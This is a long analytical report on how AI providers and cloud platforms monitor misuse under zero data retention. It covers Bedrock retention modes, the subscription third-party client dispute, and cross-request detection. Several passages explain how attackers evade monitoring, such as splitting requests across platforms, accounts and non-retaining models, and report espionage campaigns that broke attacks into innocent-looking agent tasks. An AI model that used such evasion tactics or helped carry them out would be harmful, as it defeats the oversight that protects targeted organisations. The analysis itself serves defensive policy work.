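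A monitor is harder to make trustworthy than a system that only answers questions, because its purpose is to report on what it reads. Attestation can prove which program is running, but the customer, or an auditor it trusts, needs to inspect the code to find out whether that program reports a category and a severity or a full paragraph. Providers have a good reason to resist inspection, since an attacker who knew exactly what the monitor looked for could evade it. An independent auditor who inspected the code under a confidentiality agreement might satisfy both sides.

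Updates cause more trouble. Attackers change their methods, so the provider will want to change the detector often, perhaps every week, and each change produces a new hash. If the bank has to approve every version, its monitoring falls behind, but if it accepts whatever the provider signs, it has to trust the provider again. As a compromise, the provider could publish the hash of every version in a log that it cannot rewrite. The bank could then accept updates automatically and still discover later if it had received a different version from everyone else. Tetali lists software updates among the open problems, along with appeals and incidents.

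The model reads the customer's text to answer the question before the monitor reads it, and attesting the monitor would also cover only the second reading. Unless the model runs in a sealed area too, the customer still depends on the provider's promise to discard what it processed, as under ordinary ZDR.

### What a customer could check today

Even without attestation, a customer that holds its own records can confirm that the files exist in its account and compare them with its bill. Records of work that nobody at the firm had done would expose a stolen key. The customer's cloud service can log each time the monitor opens a file or uses the key, so the customer would see a sudden increase in reading. It can also withdraw the key, though it would presumably lose the covered models. It could also arrange a test with the provider, in which an employee stages an attack over several sessions,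 to see whether a Safety Case arrives.

None of this would show what the monitor did with the text after reading it.

Having the customer hold the records also shifts legal demands for them from the provider to the customer. An order like the one that made OpenAI preserve its API logs in 2025 would not cover text that exists only in a bank's own storage. But the bank's opponents in a lawsuit can request those records, and a bank that never used to log its prompts now has an archive to search, protect and perhaps hand over. An intruder who broke into the bank's cloud account would find the same archive. This changes little for a company that already recorded its employees' use of AI, but it is a real loss for one that chose ZDR so that no record would exist anywhere. Gogia's remark that ZDR moves the burden of investigation without removing it applies even more strongly here.

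### How well the monitoring works

Anthropic's announcement of EFS, OpenAI's preview of PSP and Pogorelec's report on the public beta give no detection or false alarm rates. The customers quoted in Anthropic's announcement praise the control they will have over their data. Unsurprisingly, none reports that the system caught anything, since it had not yet been rolled out. Anthropic's published results for Claude's self-assessment do not substitute for these rates, because they concern individual conversations.

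A comparison on the same traffic would help most. A provider could replay known attacks, mixed with ordinary business use, through its single-request checks and then through the new system, and report how many more attacks the new system caught and how long it took to catch them. The provider could use its own records of past misuse, without touching any customer's storage.

Customers also need to know how many false alarms to expect, because their own staff will investigate them. If the monitor wrongly flagged one session in 10,000, a bank with 50,000 sessions a day would receive five false alarms daily and would need someone to handle them. A law firm with 500 sessions a day would receive one about every 20 days, so its staff would have little practice in recognising a real case when one arrived.

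## The case for the cloud platform as custodian

A law firm that receives one alert every 20 days might prefer to leave the monitoring to a company that handles alerts every day. It may also want that company not to be the model's developer. Many firms already keep their documents on servers they rent from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They have audited their provider, signed data protection agreements with it and told their clients about it. If the same provider runs the model and does any required monitoring, the clients' text does not reach anyone new.

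This existing trust saves customers a lot of work. Until June 2026, the developers of models on Amazon Bedrock never saw customers' data. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, that guarantee got Bedrock through procurement, legal review and pre-launch security questionnaires. Google makes a similar offer. In *Claude at scale on Google Cloud*, Larbi and Nardini (2026) list keeping regulated data in its region among the burdens that Google's service is built to handle.

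The arrangement can suit the developer too. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* promotes Bedrock's protection of both customer privacy and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

### What Bedrock promised

Under Bedrock's older promise, AWS staff could not read prompts or answers, a restriction AWS calls "zero operator access". AWS also did not store them by default, and it did not share them with the model's developer.

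One exception is that AWS may store and review an image that its software flags as apparent child sexual abuse material. According to ConductAtlas (2026), AWS also revised its Service Terms on 1 June 2026 to state that abuse detection could store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days. The previous wording mentioned automated detection but no storage period.

AWS says nothing has changed for Claude models released before Fable 5. For the Fable models, it dropped its promises on storage and sharing in June. In September, it restored the promise on sharing but dropped the one on staff access.

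### How the retention modes work

A customer tells Bedrock how much storage it will accept by choosing a mode. As of late November 2026, AWS ranked four modes from the strictest to the most permissive:

| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| none | AWS stores nothing |
| default | AWS follows the model's own policy and may store text for safety; the developer receives none |
| aws_review | AWS may store text and let its own staff read it, if the model requires this |
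| provider_data_share | In June, sharing text with the developer; now AWS treats it like aws_review |

The mode a customer chooses limits what AWS may do, and each model has its own minimum requirement. Claude Opus 4.8 requires no storage, so AWS keeps nothing from it even if the customer has chosen aws_review. The Fable models require aws_review.

Customers can set a mode for a whole account in one region or for a single project, and a project's setting overrides the account's. A law firm could set its account to "none" and one marketing project to "aws_review", and only that project could use Fable. Project settings work only on Mantle, the newer of Bedrock's two interfaces. On the older one, the firm would have to change the setting for the whole account in that region.

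When the mode is too strict for the model, the request fails. Mantle lists the model as unavailable and gives the reason, while the older interface returns an error. This design is sensible because a customer who sets the mode too strictly sees an error message and AWS stores nothing.

The regional rule can still cause unexpected errors. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that on 1 July a tester at the Japanese cloud consultancy used Fable 5 successfully from AWS's Virginia region. From Tokyo, the tester got an error because the mode "default" was not available for the model, but could not identify the cause. AWS now explains that a region the customer has not configured falls back to the model's default, which is probably what happened in Tokyo.

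If Bedrock sends a request to another region for processing, AWS also stores any retained text there. AWS launched Fable 5.1 in September with US and global routing options, so a German firm that chose global routing might have its prompts stored outside Europe.

A large organisation can restrict the modes centrally. One AWS sample policy blocks every mode except "none". Another allows AWS to store data but does not allow human review, so the Fable models cannot be used under it.

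### What changed for Claude Fable

On 9 June, customers had to choose provider_data_share before they could use Fable 5. AWS said in its launch post that Anthropic required 30 days' storage and human review, and that the data would leave AWS's boundary. But in a shorter notice about the same release, AWS (2026) told customers that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure".

Anthropic's support page also described the retained Bedrock data as stored inside AWS, as the security firm Securosis pointed out that week. Securosis suggested that both accounts could be true if the data stayed in AWS's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. Neither company had confirmed this in writing.

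Customers had three days to work out the data-sharing requirement before Anthropic asked AWS, on 12 June, to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a US export control directive. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and four days later it still required provider_data_share, according to Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026). AWS's Service Terms of 20 August still required users of certain Anthropic models to let AWS transfer their content and metadata to Anthropic.

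A comparison by ConductAtlas (2026) shows that AWS removed that clause on 1 September. For Fable 5.1, released the same day, AWS asked customers to choose aws_review instead of provider_data_share. Under that setting, Amazon's staff would do the human review and Anthropic would receive no content. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* records the switch on a real account, which had been set to provider_data_share since 9 June.

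AWS now says it does not share content with model developers "today", which leaves open whether it shared any between June and August. If it did, Anthropic's ordinary 30-day retention limit would have expired by the end of September, except for flagged conversations. Customers who never changed the old setting have also left in place a permission that AWS does not use. AWS recommends switching to aws_review, which makes sense for a cautious customer.

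AWS has also changed its instructions for getting the temporary ZDR exemption, which began on 1 September. In October, it told customers that Anthropic decided who was eligible. By late November, it was sending them to its own account team and tying the exemption to EFS. EFS entered public beta that month, and AWS itself operates it on Bedrock.

A Fable customer without ZDR cannot easily tell how much of its text AWS's staff may read, because two of AWS's pages differ. On its abuse-detection page, AWS limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, though this version of the page covers Fable 5.1 but not 5.2. On its November retention page, AWS says it may review "any request". A bank with inside information in its prompts should ask AWS which page is right.

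### OpenAI's models on Bedrock

AWS stores less from OpenAI's models. In June, it kept flagged traffic from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for up to 30 days to run automated checks, according to AWS documentation quoted in Hacker News' *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic*. The later abuse-detection page extends the rule to all of OpenAI's models except four that anyone can download. AWS does not share the stored text with OpenAI, and eligible customers can ask AWS for full zero data retention (ZDR).

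In the earlier invented example, a check with a 1% false-positive rate flagged about 100,000 of 10 million conversations. AWS would store those 100,000 under the OpenAI rule and all 10 million under the Fable rule. The OpenAI rule is better for privacy, but under it AWS could not go back and review an attack whose steps all looked harmless when they arrived.

AWS says some developers require human review as a condition of letting Amazon offer their models, so the decision to use it for Fable was not AWS's alone. A customer who trusts AWS still has to check what each developer requires.

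### The complaint that Bedrock lost its purpose

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued in June that Bedrock was valuable because it was a neutral intermediary between companies and model developers. Without that neutrality, he wrote, Bedrock "is first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". Anthropic gained access to customers' text, so regulated customers had to amend their data protection agreements and reconsider their legal basis for each use of the model.

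InfoQ quotes a Reddit commenter from a healthcare organisation that used Bedrock because it had a health-data agreement with AWS. The commenter asked whether Anthropic would sign one too. A German user called the change a deal breaker.

Farris also criticised the way AWS introduced it. Security teams had no warning, and anyone with the right key could change the setting for a whole account with one command. AWS logged changes made through Mantle under a different source from the rest of Bedrock, so a company's security software might not detect them. AWS published a policy for blocking the setting, but only after the launch.

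In AWS's defence, Anthropic imposed the requirement on every platform, so AWS could either accept it or not offer Fable. Customers had to opt in to the new mode, and doing so did not cause AWS to share text from other models. The September change met the main objection, because the healthcare organisation's text now stays with AWS, and the organisation already has an agreement with AWS.

Farris's worry about the US government is less convincing. He noted that Anthropic is subject to the CLOUD Act, a law that lets US authorities demand data American companies hold abroad. AWS is an American company too, so its European customers already faced that risk, and sharing data with Anthropic added a second company the authorities could ask.

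His complaint about notice is harder to answer. AWS gave up a central promise as soon as the developer of a sought-after model insisted, and Farris found no explanation of how AWS would tell customers if the rules changed for a model they already used. AWS could face the same demand over the next such model. Customers who depend on the promise would be safer with both a contract that requires notice and a central policy that blocks the more permissive modes.

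### Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Buying Claude from a trusted cloud company does not always keep Anthropic out. The terms Anthropic publishes for the main cloud services differ in ways that matter to a hospital or bank:

| Service | Who processes the text | Where retained text from covered models goes | Agreement for US health data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Stays in AWS | Under AWS's terms |
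| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | To Anthropic | Not available from Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Stays in Google Cloud | Under Google's terms |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | As on Anthropic's own API | Not on Anthropic's list of covered services |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | To Anthropic, which stores it on Azure if the customer chose that option | Available from Anthropic |

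The argument for a cloud custodian applies only to Bedrock and the Google-managed service. If a hospital chose Foundry because it trusts Microsoft, Anthropic would still process its patients' data. The hospital might accept that because Anthropic will sign a health-data agreement for Foundry under either hosting option, though the hospital also needs a special configuration on its Azure subscription.

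The OpenAI models that Microsoft sells and monitors itself on Foundry are different, because Microsoft is their custodian, as AWS is for Claude on Bedrock. The argument doesn't apply to Google's Gemini models on Google Cloud, because Google is both the custodian and the developer. Customers there can only ask how well Google separates its cloud business from the teams that build Gemini.

### Who sets the rules and who applies them

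Anthropic decides that Claude Fable on Bedrock needs text storage and human review. AWS stores the text, runs the checks, employs the reviewers, contacts the customer and can suspend access. AWS says it considers zero data retention (ZDR) for each account and model "in coordination with the model provider".

AWS has some relevant expertise. Researchers at its parent company, Amazon, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards that led to the export controls in June, according to Classmethod's account of Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. A cloud company can evidently find a weakness and leave the developer to fix it, and the developer should not need an archive of customers' conversations to block a technique like this one.

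Routine mistakes are harder to fix this way. If Fable's classifiers keep blocking a drug company's harmless questions on Bedrock, Anthropic cannot read those questions to find out why. AWS or the customer has to notice the problem and describe it, or send an example with the customer's permission.

The companies also have to share updates. In September, Anthropic promised customers equivalent controls whether they bought directly or through a cloud partner, Help Net Security reported. Where the cloud company operates the safeguards, it has to deploy each new detector about as quickly as Anthropic does, or attackers would have a reason to prefer the slower platform.

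### When an attacker uses several platforms

A cloud company sees only the traffic on its own platform. Suppose an attack on a bank takes 12 requests, and any monitor would recognise it after seeing five. An attacker who sent two requests through each of the five services in the table and two through Anthropic's own API would probably fail, because Anthropic runs four of those six services and would receive eight of the requests. AWS and Google would receive two each.

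An attacker who knew who ran each service could do better by sending four requests each to Bedrock, the Google-managed service and Anthropic's API, because no company would then see a fifth.

The threshold is invented, and the calculation makes Anthropic's task look easier than it would be, since Anthropic would also have to connect accounts in different names and might hold no text from customers with ZDR. But the example shows that the number of separate observers matters more than the number of services. Every cloud company that takes over the monitoring from Anthropic adds another observer that sees only part of the usage.

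The cloud company has one advantage over the developers, because it can see traffic to models from several of them. If someone used an OpenAI model on Bedrock to write an exploit and Claude to plan the break-in, both halves would pass through AWS, possibly under one account. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would see the other's half. How much AWS could reconstruct afterwards would depend on the models used. It keeps all traffic from Fable, only flagged traffic from the OpenAI model and nothing from Opus 4.8, so a careful attacker would use Opus 4.8 for any step it could handle.

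The companies could reduce the problem by checking customers' identities more thoroughly. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, a set of policy proposals published in December 2026, calls for wider know-your-customer checks where the risk justifies them, and for international cooperation against serious misuse. Such checks would make it harder to open accounts on three platforms under false names, but they would do little against an attacker with stolen keys, since each account would belong to a real company that had passed the check.

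Companies could also exchange safety signals instead of conversations. AWS might tell Google and Anthropic that an account using a certain network address had triggered several cyber flags, and they could look for the same address in their own records. Bedrock's customers would have to accept that the developer learned something about them, though far less than it would from their prompts. The companies would also need a way to correct mistakes. Otherwise, a security company that AWS wrongly suspected could come under suspicion on every platform, and neither Google nor Anthropic would have the text that could clear it.

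## The dispute over third-party clients on subscriptions

In 2026, people with personal Claude subscriptions were in a dispute with Anthropic over whose software they could use to send it their text. Bedrock's customers objected to Anthropic receiving their text, but these subscribers had already accepted that.

A harness is the program that sends a coding agent's requests and runs its commands. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness. OpenCode is an open-source alternative, and OpenClaw is a third-party tool for agents that run almost constantly. Many programmers preferred OpenCode or OpenClaw and wanted to use them with the Claude plan they already paid for.

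### Subscription sign-in and API keys

To use a subscription in a program, a person signs in on Anthropic's page, and Anthropic gives the program a credential that identifies that person in later requests. This system, OAuth, also lets people sign in to one website with their account at another. Subscribers pay a fixed fee for any amount of use up to the plan's limits. Anthropic's two large individual plans cost $100 and $200 a month. They were called Max 5x and Max 20x until late October, when Anthropic renamed them Max and Ultra, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

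Anthropic charges for every input and output token used with an API key. The key works in any program that accepts one, so OpenCode's users could always have paid this way. They preferred the subscription because it was far cheaper for heavy use.

### From the January block to the October credits

On 9 January 2026, Anthropic blocked OpenCode and Clawdbot (now called OpenClaw) from connecting to Claude subscriptions, without warning. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the block targeted tools that passed themselves off as Claude Code. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non-official Claude API connections* (2026) collected complaints from subscribers. Anthropic's abuse filters also automatically banned some users' accounts. Shihipar acknowledged that these bans were a mistake, VentureBeat reported, and by 10 January Anthropic had lifted all the ones it knew about.

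In February, Anthropic added the rule to its consumer terms, limiting subscription logins to Claude Code and Claude.ai. The blog post *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* reports that Anthropic sent legal demands to OpenCode on 19 March. OpenClaw evidently still worked on subscriptions until 4 April, when Anthropic cut it off. Subscribers could still use it with Claude through the API or a pay-as-you-go system called "extra usage", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). The Next Web (2026) put the increase in some users' costs at up to 50 times. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

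In May, Anthropic partly reversed its position and announced that paid plans would include a monthly credit for outside tools such as OpenClaw and Conductor, which could sign in through the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents. Unused credit would expire each month, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that many subscribers were angry anyway, and that some accused the company of "gaslighting" them. On 15 June, Anthropic paused the change and said in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* that SDK and third-party app usage would still count against ordinary subscription limits.

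That did not settle the matter for every tool. In July, Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, reproduced a warning from Pi, an independent coding agent, that Anthropic would charge subscribers per token for using their Claude login there. Perhaps Anthropic treated apps built on its SDK differently from independent harnesses, although its June notice does not make that distinction. Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* says the company may allow certain third-party tools at its discretion and may charge for them separately. Subscribers who rely on one of these tools therefore have no lasting promise that its price will stay the same or that it will keep working.

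Since 7 October, Anthropic has also given some subscribers monthly API credits. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 a month for the $100 plan and $200 for the $200 plan. Team plans get $20 or $100 per seat, up to $500 in total. Free, Pro and Enterprise customers get none. The credits work through an API key, so people can spend them in any third-party tool that accepts one, as 凤凰网's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026) points out. At the price that article gives for Claude Opus 5.5, $20 per million output tokens, $200 buys 10 million output tokens if the user spends nothing on input.

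### What OpenAI and Google did

OpenAI saw an opportunity in the dispute. Within about a day of the January block, OpenCode worked with OpenAI to release a version that supported ChatGPT Plus and Pro plans. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* reports that in February OpenAI formed partnerships with OpenCode and two other tools, OpenHands and RooCode. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026) described this as a competitive advantage. In May, when Anthropic announced its separate credit, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its coding agent.

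OpenAI also began pricing Codex usage by tokens instead of messages on 2 April, including on Plus and Pro plans, according to a notice quoted in Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. One message to an agent can start hours of work, so the number of messages is a poor measure of cost. With a token limit, a wasteful harness simply uses up the subscriber's allowance sooner. Willison also found that large companies on enterprise plans now pay API prices for both Codex and Claude Code, so the argument over flat fees mostly concerns individuals and smaller teams.

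OpenAI's policy suggests that a large provider can accept third-party clients on its subscriptions. But OpenAI was trying to win programmers from Anthropic and may have been willing to put up with extra costs and support problems to do so.

Google's approach looked more like Anthropic's, though most of the evidence comes from users. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people who had signed in to Google's AI Ultra plan through OpenClaw reported losing access. One of them wrote that an automated system was banning users every day at fixed times, and that a staff member had posted a short acknowledgement of the problem and then deleted it. If these accounts are accurate, Google handled its bans worse than Anthropic, which explained its block and reversed the mistaken bans within about a day.

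### Why the program matters to the provider

Shihipar's explanation was that outside harnesses create unusual traffic without the telemetry that Anthropic normally gets from Claude Code. This makes it harder to debug problems, set rate limits and help users.

A subscriber might complain that Claude forgets the beginning of long sessions. If the subscriber uses Claude Code, Anthropic's engineers know how the program shortens long conversations and can look for related errors. In another harness, the model may be working normally on a conversation that the harness has shortened badly. Anthropic can't fix that, but VentureBeat notes that users often blame the model anyway.

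Unusual traffic also makes misuse harder to recognise. An account that suddenly starts sending differently constructed requests all night might be stolen, might belong to a company reselling one subscription to many people, or might belong to a hobbyist who has just installed OpenCode. The January bans suggest that Anthropic's filters did not reliably distinguish such cases, although Anthropic did not say what triggered the bans. When a tool hides its identity, Anthropic cannot write a separate rule for its traffic.

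Anthropic has another safety reason, which received less attention than telemetry but which I think is better. A subscription login identifies one person. If an outside developer collects customers' logins, a thief who breaks into the developer's servers could steal them all. A dishonest developer could also send hundreds of people's requests through one account, and Anthropic would take them for one very busy subscriber. Anthropic forbids developers to collect or store these logins. However, a program that keeps the login on the user's own computer creates much less of this risk, and Anthropic could have allowed such programs while banning the rest.

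### Testing the telemetry argument

The table compares what Anthropic receives from Claude Code on a personal plan with what it receives from a third-party client using the same login.

| Data | From Claude Code | From another client | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers, and command results sent back to the model | Yes | Yes | Safety |
| Account, time, amount of use, network address | Yes | Yes, though the address may belong to the client maker's server | Safety and billing |
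| Name of the program | Yes | Only if the client identifies itself honestly | Safety and support |
| Speed and reliability measurements | Yes, unless the user turns them off | Only what Anthropic's servers can measure | Support |
| Error reports from the user's computer | Yes, unless the user turns them off | No | Support |
| Whether the user accepted or rejected an edit | Often | Only if a later request reveals it | Product development, some safety |
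| Website names to check against Anthropic's blocklist | Yes, unless the user turns the check off | No, unless the client adds a similar check | Safety |
| Feedback and session ratings | If the user sends them | No, unless the client passes them on | Product development and support |

Anthropic's classifiers and Claude's self-assessment still work when someone uses a third-party client, because Anthropic still receives most of what a safety team needs. If someone uses OpenCode to plan a break-in, Anthropic receives the same incriminating text as it would from Claude Code.

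The telemetry Anthropic loses contains very little about what the user is trying to do. Anthropic says that Claude Code's usage metrics contain no code or file paths. A subscriber can turn off the metrics with one setting and the error reports with another, so anyone planning misuse in Claude Code could disable both before starting.

Anthropic also accepts traffic without telemetry from API customers and, by default, from Claude Code on cloud platforms. Those arrangements would be hard to justify if Anthropic needed telemetry to detect dangerous use. API customers pay for everything they use, which makes large-scale abuse more expensive, but that is unrelated to telemetry.

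Some of the missing data has safety value. If users often stop an agent just before it deletes a folder, Anthropic could learn from the pattern that a new model is overstepping. A harness will usually include the refusal in its next request to the model so that the agent can continue, and that request then contains the evidence. But if the user closes the program in alarm, there may be no next request. The blocklist can also stop an agent from opening a site that Anthropic already considers unsafe, though another developer could build a similar check.

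Anthropic's argument is much stronger when applied to support. An engineer trying to explain why 500 sessions froze needs the error reports, and the conversation text may not help at all.

12 Grams of Carbon's *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients* argues that Anthropic also uses transcripts and patterns of accepted and rejected edits to improve Claude Code. Anthropic mostly receives the transcripts whichever client people use, but it can easily lose the record of which edits they accepted when they use a third-party client. Feedback is similarly valuable, because a programmer who uses Claude Code's feedback command sends Anthropic an explanation of what went wrong and the whole conversation, which Anthropic keeps for five years. These are good commercial reasons for Anthropic to want people to use Claude Code, but they do little to show that OpenCode is a safety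 problem.

The block did not necessarily restore Anthropic's telemetry either. Subscribers who switched to Claude Code would normally start sending it, but those who kept OpenCode and bought an API key would not. Those who moved to ChatGPT would send Anthropic neither telemetry nor text.

### What a heavy user costs

The price argument begins with the gap between what heavy users pay and the computing they use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* cites a Forbes report that a $200 monthly plan could consume about $5,000 of computing. The figure came from someone who had seen analyses of Anthropic's spending. An earlier estimate of $2,000 came from Cursor, a coding company that buys Anthropic's models and competes with Claude Code.

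Alderson argues in *No, it doesn't cost Anthropic $5k per Claude Code user* that Forbes's sources confused API prices with Anthropic's costs. At the API prices for Claude Opus 4.6, which were $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a heavy user could run up a $5,000 bill. AI Productivity, summarising this analysis, puts Anthropic's own cost at roughly a tenth of the API price, or $500. By the same estimate, an average Claude Code subscriber uses about $180 a month at API prices, which would cost Anthropic about $18.

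If both people pay $200, the result for Anthropic is

heavy user: $200 − $500 = −$300

average user: $200 − $18 = +$182.

The plan would break even if about 38% of subscribers were heavy users, given a $300 loss on each heavy user and a $182 profit on each average one (0.38 × $300 ≈ 0.62 × $182).

If $5,000 really was Anthropic's cost, then on the same plan it would lose $4,800 on the heavy user and, with costs of $180, make only $20 on the average one. About one heavy user in 240 subscribers would wipe out the profit. Alderson's reading seems more likely because the $5,000 estimate closely matches API prices, but the one-tenth ratio is also a guess, and only Anthropic knows the real figure.

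A provider can run short of computing capacity even when its plans are profitable. Axios reported in May that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity, and that a coding agent can send thousands of requests in a day, while a person might send dozens or hundreds. Anthropic may have cared as much about keeping Claude available at busy times as about losing money on a few subscribers.

Mark Jaquith, one of the users quoted by PiunikaWeb, asked why the client mattered when subscribers had the same usage limits in every program. He had a point, since using OpenCode did not let anyone exceed the plan's limits. Anthropic would have to answer that third-party clients attract people who reach those limits every week, while it set the price on the assumption that most subscribers won't.

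That may be true, but people can also run Claude Code all night. VentureBeat describes a popular plugin, named after Ralph Wiggum from *The Simpsons*, that feeds failures back to Claude until the code passes its tests. If heavy use were the whole problem, Anthropic could have lowered the limits for everyone, though its own customers would have hated it. Instead, in October it removed the cap on use in each five-hour period for verified subscribers on the $200 plan, although their weekly limit remains.

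The October API credits leave most of the price gap in place. A person who used $5,000 worth of Claude a month at API prices would spend the $200 credit in a little over a day.

### Anthropic's advantage for its own harness

Critics say that Anthropic mainly wanted to protect Claude Code. Anthropic reserves the cheap subscription price for its own product but still lets people use the same outside tools with an API key, so they argue that it cannot consider the tools themselves too dangerous. Garry's List's *Anthropic anti-competitive tactics* makes this argument and calls OpenCode the biggest casualty. The project had 460 contributors and 109,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like.

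Junaid thinks this protection has made Claude Code worse. In July he counted about 9,100 open reports of bugs and other issues, including one about complete freezes that had been open for more than six months. The count is weak evidence because any popular program collects many reports. But he is right that if subscribers could use their plan with a better harness, Anthropic would have more reason to fix the freezes.

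12 Grams of Carbon replies that Anthropic has no duty to lose money so that a competitor can grow, and that most of these competitors are companies. OpenCode's team launched its own $200-a-month plan right after the block. Artem K, a software developer quoted by VentureBeat, thought Anthropic had been gentle, because it could have banned everyone or charged them API prices for past use.

I think Anthropic was entitled to limit its discount, but price and competition explain the limit better than safety does. Anthropic's current rules for hosting companies support this view. Another company can run Claude Code on its own servers and let customers sign in with their Claude subscriptions if it leaves the program unmodified and each customer pays Anthropic directly. Those customers can still turn off telemetry, but they can't use the subscription to run a competing harness unless Anthropic allows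 it.

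## Whether serious misuse shows only across many requests

Anthropic's safety checks work on requests from both OpenCode and Claude Code because the text reaches Anthropic either way. The dispute over retention is about whether checking that text once, on arrival, is enough. OpenAI wrote in August that "some serious risks may only become visible across multiple interactions". It was referring to people who probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate several accounts or disguise threats as routine research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic defends its 30-day retention rule with the same claim.

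The claim justifies storing text only if checks on single requests miss the attack and the provider needs the text itself, not just scores or metadata, to find it later.

### Adding up weak clues

Suppose 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to send a certain kind of request, such as a question about getting past a login page. The odds that an account is an attacker's start at 1 to 99,999, and each such request doubles them:

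after 1 request: 2 to 99,999, or about 1 in 50,000

after 10 requests: 1,024 to 99,999, or about 1%

after 20 requests: 1,048,576 to 99,999, or about 91%.

A provider that banned accounts after one request would ban about 50,000 honest users for every attacker. If it waited for 20 requests, fewer than one ban in ten would be a mistake.

This works only if the requests are independent, meaning that an honest user who has sent one is no more likely to send another. With real users, one request makes related ones more likely. A programmer repairing a login page might ask five questions about it in an afternoon. If the 20 requests came in four such bursts, and each burst counted as one clue, the odds would be 16 to 99,999, or about 1 in 6,250.

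Professional network testers cause a worse problem. Suppose 1 account in 1,000 belongs to a tester who sends the same requests as an attacker. Among 100,000 accounts there would be one attacker and 100 testers, so even a thousand such requests from one account could not raise the probability that it belongs to the attacker above about 1%. The provider would need other information, such as whether the account's owner has permission to test the target.

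An attacker can also spread the requests across accounts. If twenty requests are split evenly among ten accounts, each account sends only two, and the probability for each account is then about 1 in 25,000. To combine the evidence, the provider first has to discover that the accounts are connected, perhaps from a shared payment card or network address.

The provider could do this arithmetic with risk scores alone, but the text of the requests matters when one request changes the meaning of another. A question about a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software and a later one about copying patient records are much more suspicious if they concern the same hospital, and a risk score does not include the hospital's name.

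### Two espionage campaigns

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

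This closely fits the argument for comparing requests. Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" led to its detection in mid-September 2025, but does not name the signal that raised the alarm. Over the next ten days, it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims.

A better check on single requests might still have caught the group earlier. Claude wrote exploits for particular targets, extracted password hashes and created a hidden account in a victim's database, and some of those steps look bad even without context. Anthropic responded partly by improving its cyber classifiers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds that Anthropic's most capable models now block individual requests for activities such as ransomware development and mass data theft. It does not report testing those blocks on the 2025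 campaign.

Their study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 gives some support to each side. The espionage group received the maximum risk score but used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its software chained the techniques together without waiting for a person, which is hard to see in any one request. But lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a network, was informative by itself. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Anthropic designed the scoring formula, so these numbers partly reflect its own view of what is dangerous.

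In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations by Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, two of whom were undergraduates. The group took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic does not say which access route they used or how it first found them, so the detection can't be credited to any one method.

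It does show how one set of requests can reveal the purpose of another. The operators had Claude look for unknown flaws in network and security devices, which security companies also do. In a separate stream of work, they tried to break into devices of the same kinds belonging to several governments. A check on the first stream could recognise that someone was writing an exploit, but would have trouble telling what it was for. The break-in attempts made the purpose clear. However, a check that caught those attempts as they happened would not have needed the first stream.

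### Stolen API keys

Anthropic also describes three cases in which attackers used API keys stolen from its customers to attack other organisations. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for theft and extortion, used one company's key for about three weeks. Another group tricked an AI vendor's automated test system into revealing its keys, and later attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. In the third case, a lone French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against political parties, media and their suppliers. He tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14.

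The threat report does not explain how Anthropic discovered each theft. In September, Anthropic told customers that stolen credentials were difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

Many of the thieves' requests would probably have looked harmful on their own. The activist, for instance, had Claude write a hidden script for controlling a victim's web server. A good classifier could flag that request, but Anthropic would have to compare it with what the key's owner normally sends to find out that the owner was innocent.

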